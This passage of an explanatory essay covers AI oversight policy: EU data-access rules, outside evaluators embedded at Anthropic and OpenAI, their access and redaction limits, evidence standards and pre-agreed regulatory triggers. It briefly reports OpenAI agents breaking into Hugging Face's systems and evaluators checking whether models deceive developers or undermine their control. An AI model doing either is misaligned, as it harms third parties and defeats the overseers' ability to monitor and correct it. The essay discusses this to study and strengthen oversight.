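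The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers non-public data to study risks such as harm to public debate or health. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply through a national regulator. They must disclose their funding and show that they have no commercial interest. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes on grounds such as trade secrets or security.

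In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But the law was written for platforms and search engines, so it is less clear how it applies to chatbots. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, but the data-access duties begin only when the Commission formally designates a service. Researchers can also bypass companies by asking users to donate their own records, as Sehgal and colleagues did, though donors may not be typical users.

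### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise and spoke of "employee-like access". This access protects the second step because it puts an observer where the change happens. The right to publish protects the fifth step.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing a finished model is not enough. It points out that a model can do damage inside a company long before its release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's own controls. It argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the problems behind an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company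 Hugging Face, because those problems arose earlier in development.

The companies were slower to agree on publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports, and Anthropic said the claim did not describe all of its discussions.

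Anthropic has since given outside evaluators the most access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had started working with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six of them have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly.

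On 5 November, METR published two reports from an assessment that had started in August, a month before the promise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

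The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the weakness of the arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to state its broad conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers have to trust it about much of that evidence.

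OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests.

The assessors' access is narrower than Altman suggested. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. No assessor can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

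*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which allow OpenAI to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment, which seems right.

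Fear could also stop employees from giving outside evaluators information that no contract guarantees. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, says that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, their colleagues may now be less willing to talk to evaluators.

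Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another problem. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture would each invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

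METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it credits for running their models, and it uses these credits in its own research and engineering as well as in evaluations. It also works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods would affect both assessments.

These evaluators study how AI models behave, not how AI affects the people who use it. METR has no access to Anthropic's customer data. There are good privacy reasons for this, but it means that even the outside evaluators with the deepest access so far could not tell whether users were losing skill or judgment.

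### How much proof to demand

Governments usually want evidence of a harm before they restrict its cause. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is valuable but argue that too high a standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks.

Casper and colleagues base their argument on how people produce the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose about their own products. Researchers find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure and have happened before than harms that are diffuse or new. Evidence may therefore be missing because people have not looked for it. Casper and colleagues also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation.

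One proposal is to adopt "evidence-seeking" policies, such as registering AI models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and letting outsiders carry out audits. These policies need less proof than a ban because their purpose is to find out whether there is a problem, and they restrict companies less. Their drawbacks include paperwork, which large firms can handle more easily than small ones.

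Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for evidence-based AI policy in *Science* the same year. They want evidence to guide rules, but they also want governments to speed up its production, so the two papers agree more than their titles suggest. The papers disagree mostly about burdensome restrictions. A rule based on a guess may address the wrong harm, as rules based on the deepfake forecasts for 2024 might have done, and legislators seldom repeal a rule quickly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that precaution alone gives no guidance, because restricting a technology also creates risks.

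Whether to act before a harm is detected depends partly on the cost of acting. If a measure costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 10 if the harm is real, it is worth taking when the harm is more than 10% likely. In the earlier example, a long period without evidence of harm lowered the probability of an easily detected harm from 30% to 2%, so waiting would have avoided a probably pointless rule. The same period lowered the probability of a severely self-concealing harm only to 26%, so the measure would still be worth taking. If the measure cost 5 units, the harm would have to be more than 50% likely, and neither harm would be. Concealment therefore strengthens the case for cheap measures much more than for expensive ones.

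But no reassuring study can refute a claim that a harm is severely concealed, and a government that accepted such claims without testing them would have to act on any fear. Casper and colleagues' point that evidence is biased could be misused in the same way, although they use it to call for better evidence.

Governments can ask anyone who claims that AI has damaged society's ability to detect harms to say in advance which test would show the damage, and by when. Suppose the test finds damage 80% of the time when it is real and 5% of the time when there is none. If the claim starts with a 30% chance of being true, one test that finds nothing lowers that to about 8%, and a second independent test that finds nothing lowers it to about 2%. Anyone who then says the damage is in a different step of detection needs evidence for that claim too.

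### Fixing the trigger in advance

Sceptics and people who are worried can compromise by agreeing, before the results come in, which measurements would lead to which actions. Holden Karnofsky described such "if-then commitments" for AI in 2024. Sceptics can accept them because nothing happens unless a measurement reaches the agreed threshold, and worried people can accept them because nobody can ask for more proof afterwards.

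The Montreal Protocol has a similar provision. Its members agreed in 1987 to reassess the controls on CFCs at least every four years from 1990, using the latest science, and they later tightened the controls several times.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for a law on advanced AI. One, as summarized in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), would allow training or use to be blocked when a model's capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) do not think limits like these would stop the most dangerous advances, and some members of Congress want a ban on systems too powerful for people to control.

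METR's review of Anthropic's threshold shows one way such a trigger can fail. A company that decides whether its own models have crossed the line, and stands to lose if they have, will tend to resolve doubtful cases in its own favour. The measurements may also stop working. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

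Triggers could cover effects on people as well as the abilities of models. Suppose a health service compared two groups of 3,400 colonoscopies a year, all done without AI. Doctors who used AI in their other work would do one group, and doctors who did not yet have AI would do the other. The service could agree to require regular practice without AI if the first group's detection rate was at least 2 percentage points lower. This trigger would be met in about 82% of years if the true loss was 3 points, from 28.4% to 25.4%, and in about 3% of years if there was no loss.

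Over ten years, however, that small error rate would add up to a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two bad years in a row would cut this to about 1%, and a real 3-point loss would still have about an 80% chance of setting off the trigger within three years. (As before, similar results from the same doctor mean that a real scheme would need more examinations.)

A trigger also needs a rule for missing data. If the doctors without AI dropped out, possibly because of dependence on AI, the comparison would end and the trigger could never fire. The agreement could treat a lost measurement as a reason to investigate and set a deadline for restoring it. The loss should not automatically lead to the strongest response, because systems that react to a lost signal can react wrongly, as the valves at Fukushima probably did when they closed.

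A trigger also cannot cover a harm that nobody has thought of. If governments had agreed on a trigger for ozone in 1980, they would probably have tied it to ozone levels in the upper stratosphere and missed the hole over Antarctica.
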